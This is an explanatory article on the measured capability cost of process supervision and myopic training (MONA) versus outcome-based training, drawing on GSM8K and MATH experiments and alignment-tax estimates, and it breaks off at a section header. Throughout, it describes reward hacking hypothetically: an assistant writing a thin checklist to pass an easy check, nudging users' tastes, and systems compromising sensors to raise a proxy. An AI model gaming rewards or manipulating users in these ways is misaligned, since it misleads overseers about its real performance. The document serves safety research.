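# The measured capability cost of supervising AI reasoning steps and training for short horizons

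## The training targets compared and how a capability cost is measured

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. They then train it further to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer. For this further training they have to pick a target. They can train the model to copy people, to take steps that an overseer approves of, or to reach good results by whatever steps work.

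Researchers in AI safety worry most about the last of these, because a system that learns only from results may learn to produce results that merely look good, using methods nobody would have approved. Copying people and following an overseer seem safer, but a system that can only do what people demonstrate or understand could end up less capable than one without that limit. Since 2022 researchers have run experiments that bear on the size of this capability cost, first in school mathematics and later in programming and multi-turn tasks.

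### Five ways to train a booking assistant

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a table for six on Friday at a restaurant that can cater for a nut allergy. The assistant searches the web, reads some menus and fills in a form. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that picks the next action or piece of text given everything so far.

The simplest target is *imitation*. The developer collects records of people booking tables and trains the policy to reproduce them, without rewarding successful bookings. For mathematics, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used solutions that people had written step by step.

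*Filtered sampling* trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. The assistant tries the booking many times, and a check keeps only the attempts that end in a confirmed table for training. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions to each word problem and discarded those with a wrong final answer. They point out that the method falls between imitation and training on results. The policy learns by imitation, but the filter selects attempts by their results, so the policy shifts towards whatever gets results. An attempt that ignored the allergy but happened to book a safe restaurant would still pass the filter.

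Under *process supervision*, an overseer gives feedback on each intermediate step. The overseer gives the AI a good mark for searching for nut-free kitchens and a bad mark for picking a restaurant whose menu has no allergy information, even if that restaurant would have been fine.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a more recent proposal, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA). Before anyone knows the outcome, an overseer forecasts how useful an action will be later. This forecast is the non-myopic approval. The optimization is myopic because training reinforces each action only by the reward for that action. The assistant gets credit for phoning the restaurant about allergies because the overseer expects the call to help, regardless of what happens on Friday.

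In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts and receives a score, and training raises the probability of actions associated with high scores. With *outcome supervision*, the score depends only on the final result, such as whether the restaurant confirmed a table for six. Training therefore tends to make every action in a successful attempt more likely, including any that did not help get the table.

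People cannot score millions of attempts by hand, so developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final results, and a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scored a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step is correct. Three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 score about 0.41, while three steps at 0.8 score about 0.51, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. A developer can use the reward model to provide the reward in training, or leave the policy unchanged and use *best-of-N*, which means sampling N answers and returning the one that the reward model scores highest.

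### Why step feedback seems safer

In 2022, Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, made the safety case for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It argued that nobody knows how to specify an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. As systems get better at raising the proxy, they will eventually do so by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier than doing the job. A system judged by whether each part of its work makes sense has no outcome measure to game.

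In a more everyday example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant that learns from total user satisfaction may nudge users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later shift in their tastes does not change the reward for the action that caused it, so training gives the assistant no incentive to nudge them.

Both groups saw that this could have drawbacks. Ought conceded that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any one metric. Uesato and colleagues added that step feedback needs an overseer who understands the work. For example, a developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power consumption and area, but only someone who knows how to design a chip can judge the individual design decisions.

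### Step feedback and a short horizon are separate choices

Rating each action separately is not enough to remove the incentive to nudge users. If training credits an action with the ratings of later actions as well as its own, an early nudge is still rewarded through the friendlier ratings that follow. A developer therefore has to choose both whether to give feedback on steps or final results and how far back in time training carries reward. Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, drew this distinction in the comments under Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post on *MONA*, noting that one can have process-based feedback and still propagate rewards backwards.

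The *optimization horizon* is the number of later steps whose rewards can influence how training reinforces an action. Myopic optimization sets it to zero. (Farquhar and colleagues count the present step too, so in their numbering a myopic agent has a horizon of one.)

For example, suppose the booking assistant works in two steps. It first writes a checklist of what the user wants, and an overseer scores the checklist for accuracy. It then books a table, and the overseer scores the booking against the checklist. A full checklist earns 0.9, but few restaurants meet all of it, so the booking averages 0.5. A checklist that contains only "table on Friday" is accurate but incomplete, and earns 0.7. Almost any restaurant satisfies it, so the booking earns 1.0.

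| First step | Reward for the checklist | Reward for the booking | Credit to the first step, full horizon | Credit to the first step, myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checklist | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Thin checklist | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The overseer gives the same step-level scores in both cases, but training over the full horizon favours the thin checklist, while myopic training favours the full one. Writing a thin checklist to pass an easy inspection is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the policy earns high reward through an unintended strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps.

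Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the difference as one between two sources of foresight. An agent can take the future into account because the overseer put a forecast into the reward, or because the training procedure adds up the rewards that an action later leads to. They consider the first source much easier to control, since the agent gains only from plans that made sense to a person. They think most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from the second, which is a reason to expect myopic training to reduce capability.

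Step-level feedback over a full horizon is common in language model training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sampled a group of answers to each question and normalized the rewards within the group. With outcome supervision, every token (a word or part of one) in an answer received the same normalized reward. With process supervision, a reward model scored each step, and each token received the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and every later step through the end of the answer.

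The pattern persists in current work on agents. In *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) score intermediate products such as citations and arithmetic with automatic checks, and assign each score to the step that produced the item. But when they update the policy, they compare attempts by the sum of these scores from the current step to the end.

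Summing step rewards can go wrong even in plain mathematics. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained this way learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the general problem is that a few high-scoring steps can make up for wrong ones. *Stop Summation* instead credits each step with the lowest reward among that step and the ones after it. This removes the gain from adding easy steps, but it doesn't make the training myopic, because a step's credit still depends on later steps.

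Other researchers have paired step feedback with local credit. In one of their methods, Uesato and colleagues treated each reasoning step as a separate episode. The policy proposed 96 candidate steps, the PRM picked the best, and the solution continued from there. They then trained the policy on the chosen steps. The labels included some foresight, since annotators had to mark a step as a major mistake if the correct answer could not be reached without undoing it. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a policy adds and drops pieces of evidence as it works, and each process reward goes to the stretch of text that produced the action, so a useful deletion can gain credit even when the bad addition before it loses credit.

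Information about outcomes can also enter training through the feedback itself. If an overseer sees what happened and then marks the earlier steps accordingly, those step-level marks reflect the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action, which rules out several popular ways of generating step labels automatically.

### Measuring the cost

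An *alignment tax* is the performance, compute, money or time that a developer gives up by using a safer method. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI when he wrote it, separates three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax covers researcher time, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess of this tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI instruction-following model built from GPT-3, was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is delay, which he put at about nine months for GPT-3 and about three months by the time he wrote.

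It is hard to judge how much a lost benchmark point matters, so Leike converts performance taxes into inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers. If the safer model needs T percent more of it to match the old score, the tax is T percent. Suppose the safer booking assistant succeeds less often, and best-of-2 on every request restores the old success rate. Each request now takes two runs instead of one, so the tax is 100 percent. Leike also puts the tax for best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks at 40 percent, but this seems to be a slip, since three extra runs on a tenth of the tasks add only 30 percent.

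The conversion assumes that something can tell better answers from worse ones and that the safer policy produces the good answer at least some of the time. If the safer policy never finds a strategy that the other policy uses, no number of samples will close the performance gap, and the tax in these units has no finite value.

The tolerable tax depends on how the model is used. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model in a competitive market, but he could imagine accepting a tenfold or hundredfold cost for AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would otherwise take 1 percent of a new model's development budget, a 1,000 percent tax would raise its share to only 11 percent. The tax is negative when the safer method performs better, as Lightman and colleagues claimed for process supervision.

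A change in capability can also be measured in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define the *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to bring the same improvement. If the technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C, and reaching that score without it would take an estimated compute C′, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use tools such as a calculator, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain above 20 on those benchmarks.

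The ratio falls below one when a safer method lowers performance. If the safer method only reaches the score that the ordinary method gets with half the compute, the ratio is 0.5. These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, and they do not place high confidence in any single estimate. A technique that helps on one benchmark also improves overall capability less than extra training compute, which tends to help everywhere.

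Either measure of capability cost needs a meaningful score. *Observed reward* is the score used in training, and *true performance* is success on the task as its designers intended it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy meets this strict condition only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant.

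In the booking example, full-horizon training earns an observed reward of 1.7 and myopic training earns 1.4, even though the myopic assistant serves the guest with the allergy better. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to lose observed reward almost by definition, because it does not optimize the total, so a lower training score alone is not evidence of reduced capability.

### What to check in a comparison

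A fair comparison of horizons gives both training methods the same feedback. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues kept the rewards identical and varied only how far back training propagated them. Their results are therefore evidence about the effect of the horizon, but not about the value of step labels. Uesato and colleagues compared imitation, which learned from full human-written solutions, with filtered sampling, which had mostly final answers. The gap between the two therefore reflects both the training target and the amount of information.

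It also matters whether the researchers trained the policy. Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and compared reward models by best-of-N. Their results are good evidence about which reward model picks better answers, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the policy adapts to the reward model and may learn to make errors the reward model misses.

The measured score needs the same scrutiny. In school mathematics, a correct final answer is close to what the designers want, though a solution can reach it through a wrong step. When an agent helps produce the evidence for its own success, as the booking assistant does with its checklist, only a test not used in training can show which arm did better.

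Labels cost money, and some training methods need more of them than others. Uesato and colleagues counted 1 to 4 tokens of human supervision per question for filtered sampling and hundreds for imitation. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers automatically but had to hire people to mark steps. In their smaller experiments, they labeled steps cheaply with a large reward model instead, but that model was trained on human step labels.

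## Grade-school mathematics in 2022: step labels and final answers nearly tie

Earlier researchers had mostly compared step-level and final-answer training on algorithmic tasks such as sorting lists, where a program can write out every correct step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them.

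The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on 7,118 of the problems and tested it on 1,319 others. *Final-answer error* is the share of test questions a system gets wrong. A program can measure it because every answer in GSM8K is a whole number. *Trace error* is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step. Two people measured it by reading each system's solutions to 200 questions it had answered correctly.

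Trace error includes reasoning mistakes that an answer check misses. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. One of the trained models calculated that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and gave the correct answer of 12.

### Expert iteration and its three variants

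The team started from two policies. The imitation policy learned from the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. The prompted policy was the original language model with five solved examples in its prompt and no training on the other human solutions.

They then improved both policies by *expert iteration*, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. In Hex, a slow search looks several moves ahead and finds better moves than a neural network picks without searching. The network learns to imitate the search, then guides the next search to even better moves. For word problems, sampling replaces the search. The policy produces 96 attempts, a selection rule picks out good ones, and the policy trains on those. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds and kept the best model, using three selection rules.

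The final-answer rule repeatedly samples attempts and keeps those that reach the correct answer. *STaR* (2022) had introduced this method and reported that many poor explanations pass the filter when guesses are often right, as with yes-or-no questions. This is less of a problem with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess.

The ORM rule selects the complete attempt that an outcome reward model (ORM) scores highest. The ORM follows the design of Cobbe and colleagues. In its training data, every step of a solution has the same label, which shows whether the solution ended in the correct answer.

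The PRM rule uses the process reward model to pick each next step from 96 candidates and stops at an answer or after 15 steps. To train the PRM, the team asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and all later ones as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels. The team chose hard problems for this labeling, where the imitation policy's most common answer was wrong.

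At test time, every system again generated 96 solutions per question. Without a reward model, the team chose the most common answer. With one, they added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

### Final-answer error

| Training of the policy | Selection at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
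| Prompted, then final-answer rule | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Prompted, then final-answer rule | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Prompted, then ORM rule | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then ORM rule | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM rule | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

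On this measure, the policy trained to imitate people beat the policy trained on final answers by 1.2 points under majority voting and by 1.8 points with an ORM, or about 16 and 24 questions. It used far more human supervision per question.

The two best systems, at 12.7% and 12.9%, differ by about three questions out of 1,319. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these scores can't establish which system is better. The benchmark also has more than three flawed questions. *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong reference answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 GSM8K test problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) was stricter and removed 26 of 300 questions as badly written. Such flaws probably hurt both systems about equally, but they make a three-question gap even less informative.

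Both of the best policies also began by imitating human solutions, so the near tie doesn't compare pure step feedback with pure outcome feedback. The best system without that start used the ORM rule and had an error rate of 13.8%. In their conclusion, Uesato and colleagues compare this with the PRM-trained policy's 12.9%, which puts process supervision ahead by 0.9 points, or about 12 questions. They did not apply the PRM rule to the prompted policy, so the experiment doesn't measure how well step labels would work without human solutions to start from.

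A narrower comparison changes only the reward model that selects among the same imitation policy's answers. The PRM did slightly better than the ORM, with 14.1% error against 14.8%. But the team had started the PRM from the ORM's parameters because 1,560 solutions is a small training set. The PRM had therefore already learned from outcome labels, so the 0.7-point difference measures what step labels add to them.

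The type of supervision also made no clear difference on new material. The team tested six of the systems, without further training, on 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder collection. The systems' final-answer error ranged from 63.2% to 67.7%.

All the GSM8K figures above rely on 96 attempts per question. The gaps were larger when each policy gave only one answer, always choosing the most likely next token. Imitation had an error of 41.1%, against 36.4% for the prompted policy trained with the final-answer rule. Among the policies that started from imitation, the error was 34.4% with the PRM rule and 31.2% with the ORM rule. Outcome feedback had the lower error in both comparisons, by 4.7 points (about 62 questions) in the first and 3.2 points (about 42 questions) in the second.

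One likely reason for the larger gap is that expert iteration trains a policy to produce in one attempt what previously took many attempts and a selection rule, while plain imitation has no such stage. Extra sampling can make up for this. A majority vote over 96 answers cut the imitation policy's error to 22.3%, so it would need between 2 and 96 samples to match the 36.4% that the outcome-trained policy reached with one. In Leike's units, this extra inference compute is a real alignment tax. Majority voting also closed the gap between the PRM-trained policy and the ORM-trained one, with errors of 17.6% and 17.8% respectively.

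### The PRM rule as myopic training

The PRM rule is an early case of myopic optimization because it selects each step separately, so nothing that happens later can change which step enters the training data. The ORM rule adds either all of a solution's steps or none of them, so an early step can be included because of the steps that follow it.

Suppose the policy can begin a solution either by restating the question, which the PRM scores at 0.98 because a restatement is hard to get wrong, or by doing the first calculation, which scores 0.95. The PRM rule picks the restatement, even if solutions that begin with the calculation more often reach the correct answer. In problems of two to eight steps, such choices can do only limited harm, because the policy can still do the calculation next.

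The PRM rule still does not qualify as MONA, because Farquhar and colleagues exclude approval based on observed outcomes. The PRM inherited outcome labels from the ORM, and the annotators who corrected it saw the whole attempt, including its final answer, next to a reference solution.

The experiment therefore offers early evidence that a myopic target can match a full-horizon one, at least with heavy sampling at test time. It can't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the ORM and PRM runs differ both in the labels used to train the reward model and in whether they select single steps or whole solutions. These two differences could offset each other.

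A side experiment suggests one way that selecting step by step can hurt. When the team selected among candidates for each step at test time, instead of among complete solutions, final-answer error rose by about 1 point with the PRM and 3 points with the ORM. The first author read through the failures and found that all 96 candidates for a step often made the same mistake, so a reward model with better foresight would not have helped in those cases. Complete solutions varied more, because small differences in early steps led to different later ones.

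### Trace error and what the ORM learned

The type of feedback barely affected final-answer error but seemed to affect trace error. Under majority voting, 19.8% of the correct answers from the policy trained on final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the imitation policy. Using an ORM at test time lowered these figures to 12.4% and 4.4%, still 8 points apart. Applying the final-answer rule to the imitation policy reduced its final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, but this change was not statistically significant.

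The raters often disagreed about these solutions. In the table, the low end of each range counts only solutions that both raters marked as wrong, and the high end counts those that either rater marked. For the 12.4% and 4.4% systems, the low ends are 2.1% and 0.6%, or roughly four solutions and one solution out of 200, so most of the gap comes from solutions the raters disagreed on. The two raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most solutions were fine. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34. One annotator marked a solution as wrong because of a blank line before the answer. The direction of the effect is the same in both comparisons, but its size is uncertain, and the two best systems, at 3.4% and 3.8%, are indistinguishable.

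Fewer wrong steps may also help a system choose which questions to decline. If it declines the 30% on which its reward model is least confident, the error rate on the rest falls about fivefold for the imitation policy with the PRM, from 14.1% to 2.7%, but only about threefold for the prompted policy trained on final answers. The team suggested that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when correct answers come with sound steps, but they had not tested this explanation.

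Training the prompted policy with the ORM rule instead of the final-answer rule cut its trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, although both rules use only final-answer labels. The team found a probable cause when they compared the ORM's predictions with human judgments of individual steps. The ORM agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. The team suspects that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. An ORM trained on enough solutions then becomes a rough step checker, and a policy trained against it gets a form of process supervision without anyone labeling steps.

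This also helps explain why the two best systems nearly tied, since their reward models had learned much the same thing. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback needs fewer labels than step feedback when only the final answer matters, but that low trace error requires either step feedback or a reward model that emulates it.

They expected the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. A wrong step in a word problem usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user can raise the user's reported satisfaction. The tie may not hold for harder mathematics problems. A year later, Lightman and colleagues reported that process supervision did clearly better on competition questions. GSM8K now leaves little room to detect differences, since leading models scored about 95% by early 2025, according to Vendrow and colleagues, but researchers were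 still using it to compare step and answer rewards in 2026.

More recent work supports the doubt about other domains. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models were rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work, yet they became better at locating the first wrong step. Three Qwen3 models improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points on agent tasks, with smaller and less even gains than in mathematics. Judging a mathematical answer normally requires checking the derivation, but an agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

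## Competition mathematics in 2023: the claim of a negative alignment tax

In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more step labels. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems for high school students, on topics from pre-algebra to counting and simple calculus. Uesato and colleagues had found a near tie on school arithmetic, but process supervision performed clearly better on these problems. The OpenAI team concluded that process supervision was both the safer and the more capable method.

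### Collecting 800,000 step labels

One fixed model, the generator, wrote every solution. The team started with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback and fine-tuned it on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. To teach it to write one step per line, they sampled solutions from it, kept those with the correct final answer and trained it on them. They intended this training to teach the format and no new skills. After that, they trained only the reward models that choose among the generator's solutions.

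To train the PRM, they paid people to mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral step is correct and reasonable but doesn't advance the solution. Applicants had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 trial questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, roughly 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues had. To get enough problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept the other 500 for testing.

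At first, the labelers built solutions one step at a time. They rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but barely moved towards an answer. After collecting about 5% of the labels, the team switched to labeling complete solutions.

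Labelers then read each solution from the top and stopped at the first negative step. The team chose this rule to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a solution that is correct throughout, an outcome label and a full set of step labels carry the same information. For a wrong solution, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. Labeling later steps would give process supervision a further advantage. The rule also keeps the human effort similar for both methods in fields without an answer key, where anyone judging a whole solution has to look for the first mistake.

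The team mostly picked solutions to label that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their latest PRM. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these, so labeling them was likely to improve it. As a result, only 14% of the labeled solutions reached the correct answer, although 73% of the labeled steps were correct.

A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, so a solution with steps at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 scores 0.34, while one with three steps at 0.85 scores 0.61. Multiplying also penalizes length. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 scores 0.60, slightly below the one with three steps at 0.85. Scoring each solution by its weakest step would rank the ten-step solution higher, but the two methods performed about equally well on the test problems, with 78.2% solved using the product and 77.6% using the weakest step.

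The ORM needed no human labels. The team sampled 100 solutions to each problem, checked the final answers automatically and trained the ORM to predict whether a solution would pass the check.

### The large-scale result

The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. The PRM's top choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems. Hunter Lightman, in the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023), reported 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The best result before GPT-4 was 50.3%.

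The PRM's lead over the ORM is 5.8 points, or 29 problems. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, but both reward models chose from the same solutions to the same problems, so the difference is more reliable than those errors suggest. The PRM did better at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose.

On the easiest problems, the ORM's choices became slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that the ORM scored highly. The PRM continued to choose well from the same solutions.

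These results can't show how much of the gap comes from the step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and sampled uniformly, while PRM800K consisted mainly of convincing wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues could not simply train the ORM on PRM800K because so few of its solutions were correct, and mixing in uniformly sampled solutions did not improve the ORM. They therefore describe the two training sets as not directly comparable.

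A second difference is that the automatic check marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. These false positives may have taught the ORM to accept bad reasoning.

### The small-scale comparison

To separate these factors, the team repeated the experiment with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three kinds of reward model on the same solutions. They used the large PRM instead of human labelers because hiring people for so many variants would have cost too much.

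Suppose a solution has six steps and the correct final answer, but its fourth step is wrong. The three kinds of supervision would label it as follows:

| Supervision | Label for this solution |
|---|---|
| Process supervision by the large PRM | Steps 1 to 3 correct, step 4 wrong |
| Outcome supervision by the large PRM | Whole solution wrong |
| Outcome supervision by checking the final answer | Whole solution correct |

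The large PRM marked a step as wrong if it gave the step more than a 20% chance of being negative. For outcome supervision, it marked a solution as correct only if it had marked no step as wrong.

The researchers tested each reward model by best-of-500 selection. Process supervision did best at every training set size, and outcome labels from the large PRM worked noticeably better than final-answer checks. False positives therefore explain part of the gap between step labels and answer checks. Lightman attributes the rest of the gap to the extra detail in step labels, and said in his talk that much more outcome data might close it.

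Lightman and colleagues consider outcome supervision by the large PRM the more relevant baseline because they suspect that MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they leave the choice to the reader. The answer check seems the more realistic alternative for a developer deciding whether to pay for step labels, because the other baseline avoids false positives only by using a model trained on 800,000 human step labels.

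"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes the advantage of process supervision to easier *credit assignment*, which means working out which part of an attempt caused its result. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one failed adds little. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) has to infer what went wrong from many such failures. The training labels for a process-supervised reward model (PRM) show where the error is and confirm that the earlier steps were sound.

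The small-scale results may also explain the near tie in 2022. In the OpenAI experiment, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better when both had plenty of data. Lightman and colleagues therefore think Uesato and colleagues had too few step labels to see the difference. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models and problems, and neither varied these one at a time.

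### Exams the model had not seen

Some MATH problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's pretraining data, since people discuss them online. The team expected this to help every method about equally. To check, they also tested the methods on exam questions released after that data was collected. The questions came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take for university credit, and from two American mathematics competitions, the AMC 10 and AMC 12. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

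| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the counts for the separate exams add up to 234.)

The PRM led on every exam, and its overall lead of 9.1 points over the ORM was larger than on MATH. Most of that lead came from the AP exams, where the PRM got about 19 more of the 150 questions right. On the competition questions, which are closer to MATH, it was ahead by only 3 or 4 questions out of 84. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so part of the PRM's lead there is due to the ORM transferring poorly to new material. The PRM still beat majority voting by about 10 questions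 on the same exams, including chemistry and physics, although its step labels all came from mathematics.

### Converting the gain into training compute

Davidson and colleagues later estimated the compute-equivalent gain of process supervision. They put its advantage over outcome supervision at about 8 percentage points, then compared the two model sizes in the OpenAI experiments. With outcome supervision, the small models solved about 52% of the problems and the large ones 72%, a gain of 20 points with 200 times more training compute.

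They assumed a log-linear relationship, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Eight points is 8/20 of the improvement from a 200-fold increase, so the compute-equivalent gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

By this estimate, switching from outcome labels to step labels helped about as much as training the underlying model with eight times more compute.

The figure is sensitive to small changes in the score difference, which is in the exponent. A gain of 6 points would give a factor of about 5, and a gain of 10 points a factor of about 14. For the large-scale gap of 5.8 points, the same formula gives a little under 5. The slope also comes from only two model sizes, and the large and small ORMs were trained on different numbers of solutions as well as differing in compute.

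The formula also leaves out that the small models' step labels came from a PRM built on GPT-4, which had about 200 times their pretraining compute. A developer with only the small models would need people to supply those labels. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the gain was large by 2023 standards, but the exact factor of eight means little.

### The claim and the case for safety

Lightman and colleagues wrote that "process supervision in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), added the qualifier "at least in the math domain". In the paper, the team also wrote that they did not know how far the results would generalize beyond mathematics.

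They thought the sign of the tax mattered because companies are under pressure to deploy their most capable model. Companies may not use a safety method that lowers performance, but they could have commercial reasons to adopt one that raises it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) had made a related prediction that impressive results from process-based feedback might shift researchers' habits. Those habits had come to favour end-to-end training, which had repeatedly beaten more structured systems in image recognition and language processing.

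The team gave several reasons to expect process supervision to be safer. It rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse, so the reasoning is more likely to be understandable. Outcome labels convey preferences less precisely and make them harder to scrutinize. The team also repeated Ought's warning that a model may learn to exploit an imperfect outcome measure.

### What the experiments tested

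Most of these reasons concern a policy that learns from the reward. In the OpenAI experiments, the team did no reinforcement learning with either reward model, so the policy learned nothing from them. They state this plainly in the paper, and Lightman called it an open question whether the labels could be used to train a better generator. OpenAI was less clear in its announcement, which began by saying that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Jeremy Kahn, in Fortune (2023), wrongly reported that the company had used human feedback on each step to train the language model itself.

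The measured gain therefore applies only to choosing among a fixed set of solutions. It might shrink in reinforcement learning if the policy learned to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

Lightman and colleagues give examples of such mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways to return the same colour, one for each colour. But Bob now has two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten ways, and the probability is 1/3 instead of 1/6. The PRM accepted the faulty step. With best-of-N, such a mistake affects only one problem, but in reinforcement learning the policy would get a high reward for this kind of argument and could learn to use it more often.

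Early readers of the announcement objected that the experiments measured capability and supported the safety claim only by analogy. This objection seems right. The team graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they did not report even trace error, the nearest equivalent of unsafe behavior in the 2022 study. One reader asked what a misaligned *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer) would look like in a mathematics problem. The closest thing to direct safety evidence is the ORM's decline on easy problems as the number of samples grew. It suggests that optimizing against an ORM can expose flaws more readily than optimizing against a PRM, but the decline was slight, and the flaws led to wrong answers rather than harmful actions.

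The safety argument that the team borrowed from Ought also requires more than step labels. Ought had in mind systems built from parts whose roles people understand, each doing a small task that makes sense by itself. In the MATH experiments, people could read each written step, but the generator and the PRM were both large neural networks whose internal workings nobody could inspect in the same way. The labels were also not independent of outcomes, because labelers saw the correct final answer to each problem and the team used an answer check to decide which solutions to show them. The approval therefore doesn't meet the conditions of MONA.

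Other readers were not surprised that more detailed human feedback gave better results. The small-scale experiment partly addresses this objection, since all three kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions. But a step label still carries more information than an outcome label, and outside that experiment people have to provide the step labels.

### The price of the labels

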